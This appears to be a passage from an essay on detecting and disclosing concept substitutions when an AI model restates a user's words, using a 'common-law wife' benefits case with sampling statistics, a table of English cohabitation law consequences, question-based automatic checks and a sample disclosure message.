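p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

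The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It gives the upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Random cases, all correct | Rough limit (3/n) | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Even if experts find no substitutions in 30 test cases, a model that handles 10,000 claims a year could still make more than 900 substitutions annually. This calculation assumes that the experts notice every error and that the test cases resemble later ones.

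Random sampling finds rare problems inefficiently. If two concepts disagree in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 30 has only a 45% chance of including at least one such conversation. Five chosen situations revealed three differences between "common-law wife" and "spouse" because whoever picked them already suspected where the concepts would differ.

For the same reason, the test doesn't show that a model which writes "spouse" is wrong 60% of the time. That share depends on which situations the tester picked, and replacing the two brothers with another unmarried couple would raise it to 80%. To estimate an error rate, testers would also have to find out how common each situation is. If 5% of the people who say "common-law wife" were still married to someone else, and the model went wrong for all of them and nobody else, its error rate would be 5%.

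A developer probably needs to test chosen cases to find the faults and random cases to estimate how often they occur. The rate matters little to Mark, because he has only one case and needs to know whether the model got it right.

### Comparing consequences

Boundary cases can miss a mistake about what follows from a category. Suppose the model calls Julie a "cohabitant", defined as someone who lives with a partner as if married. Mark might classify every case as a lawyer would, including the couple of eight years and leaving out the brothers, and still be wrong about what the category means for the house. Of Šarčević's three features, boundary cases test scope, but legal effects need a separate test.

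The model could ask Mark what he expects to happen and compare his answer with the law. The table assumes that he expects Julie to have the same rights as a wife.

| Event | What Mark expects | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| He claims Universal Credit | A joint claim | A joint claim |
| He dies without a will | Julie gets £411,000 | Julie gets nothing automatically |
| Julie asks a court for a share of his estate | She can ask for more than she needs to live on | She can ask only for maintenance, though courts interpret this broadly |
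| They separate | A court can divide the house and pensions, and order him to support her | The court starts from the position that he owns the whole house. She can claim a share by proving that she paid towards it or that they had an understanding about it. The court cannot divide his pension or order him to support her, though he may owe child maintenance |

The last two rows come from the Ministry of Justice's account of the current law. They also show why a label can be harmless in one document and harmful in another. If Mark only wanted to claim benefits, "wife" would be inaccurate but would not change the amount. In advice about separation, the same word could lead Julie to give up work to look after their daughter without asking for a share of the house.

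This test finds the mistakes that matter most to people, and it works even for someone who cannot explain what he means by a word. Its main weakness is that nobody can list every consequence. A model that checks inheritance might miss pensions or immigration. The test also requires current law for the right place. If the family moved to Scotland, Julie could make limited claims that she cannot make in England, even though Mark would still use the same word for her.

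The model may also have chosen the right category even when the consequences differ. "Not married" is correct even though Mark will dislike what follows from it. The model should keep that category and tell Mark the consequences so that he can make a will.

### Leaving the check to a program

Few people would run these tests by hand on every form, so developers would like to automate them. The usual measures of translation quality are poor at detecting substituted concepts, as the "troublemaker" error in the English–Mizo study showed. A restatement of Mark's letter that wrongly calls Julie his wife could still score well if it gets his address, his job and his daughter's age right.

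Asking questions about the content is more promising. *AskQE*, a 2025 paper by Dayeon Ki, Kevin Duh and Marine Carpuat, describes a system for people who cannot read the language they are translating into. A language model writes questions about the original text and answers them twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation. If the answers differ, the translation may contain a serious error. On medical translations, the system's verdicts agreed with human ratings more closely than the other automatic measures tested did.

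This improves on comparing words, but the result depends on the choice of questions. "Who does Mark live with?" would get a similar answer from "common-law wife" and from "wife". "Have Mark and Julie had a wedding?" would expose the difference, because the original does not say that they have. The system also relies on back-translation, so it could miss the French *concubine* for the same reason a person would.

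A developer could instead ask a second model directly whether the restatement has changed the meaning. But that model may fill the gap with its own knowledge, as the models in the software terminology study did when they accepted incomplete definitions. It may accept "wife" because people use the word loosely. It would be better to ask the model to describe a situation in which the original is true and the restatement is false. Mark's own situation is one, and he could confirm it in a few seconds. The model would then suggest boundary cases, and the person who knows the facts would judge them.

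The myth of the "common-law wife" is so well known that a current model could probably find the problem with the phrase without help. A private meaning of "carer" or "family", which no model can look up, would be a harder test.

### Telling the user

None of these tests helps Mark unless somebody tells him the result. A useful disclosure would give his word, the category that the model used instead, the difference it knows about, and who can correct it. For example:

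> You called Julie your common-law wife. I wrote "partner, living together, not married". This does not change your Universal Credit claim. But if you die without a will, Julie will not inherit as a wife would, and the house will go to your daughter. Please correct me if you and Julie are married, or if either of you is married to someone else.

The official needs only one line: "Applicant's words: 'my common-law wife'. They live together as a couple and are not married." This keeps the original phrase next to the restatement, so the official can ask about it. It also separates Mark's words from the model's interpretation, which a caseworker cannot easily do with the Home Office's asylum summaries.

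Different people can correct different parts. Only Mark and Julie know whether they have married. The department decides whether they count as a couple, and Mark and Julie can challenge its decision. Nobody in the conversation can change the intestacy rules, but Mark can avoid them by making a will.

The message to Mark is about 60 words and would take him 15 or 20 seconds to read. That is worth his time when £411,000 depends on it and nearly half of people in his position hold the mistaken belief. But a long form may contain 20 terms that differ slightly from everyday usage. Notes like this on all of them would come to about 1,200 words, and many people would stop reading before they reached the one about the house.

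A note might not work even if Mark read it. The University of Exeter's *Cohabitation, the Common Law Marriage Myth and Law Reform Report* says that campaigns have tried to correct the myth since 2004. By the university's figures for England and Wales, belief in it fell by only one percentage point between 2005 and 2018. The Conversation's *Common law marriage a myth nearing its end* gives a steeper but still slow decline, from 56% in 2000 to 46% in 2018. A message about Mark's own house, at the moment he asks about it, would probably be harder to ignore than a leaflet, but this would need a trial.

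A model should therefore be selective about explanations. It could write one when a plausible fact about the user would change the result, or when the user seems to expect a consequence that will not follow. The note about Julie meets both conditions, but replacing "laid off" with "unemployed" on the same form would normally meet neither.

To disclose only the important substitutions, the model must detect when it has changed something important. Keeping the user's own words on the record doesn't require it to detect the change. Keeping them adds a few words per term and lets Mark, Julie or an official compare the original wording with the restatement if a problem appears later.
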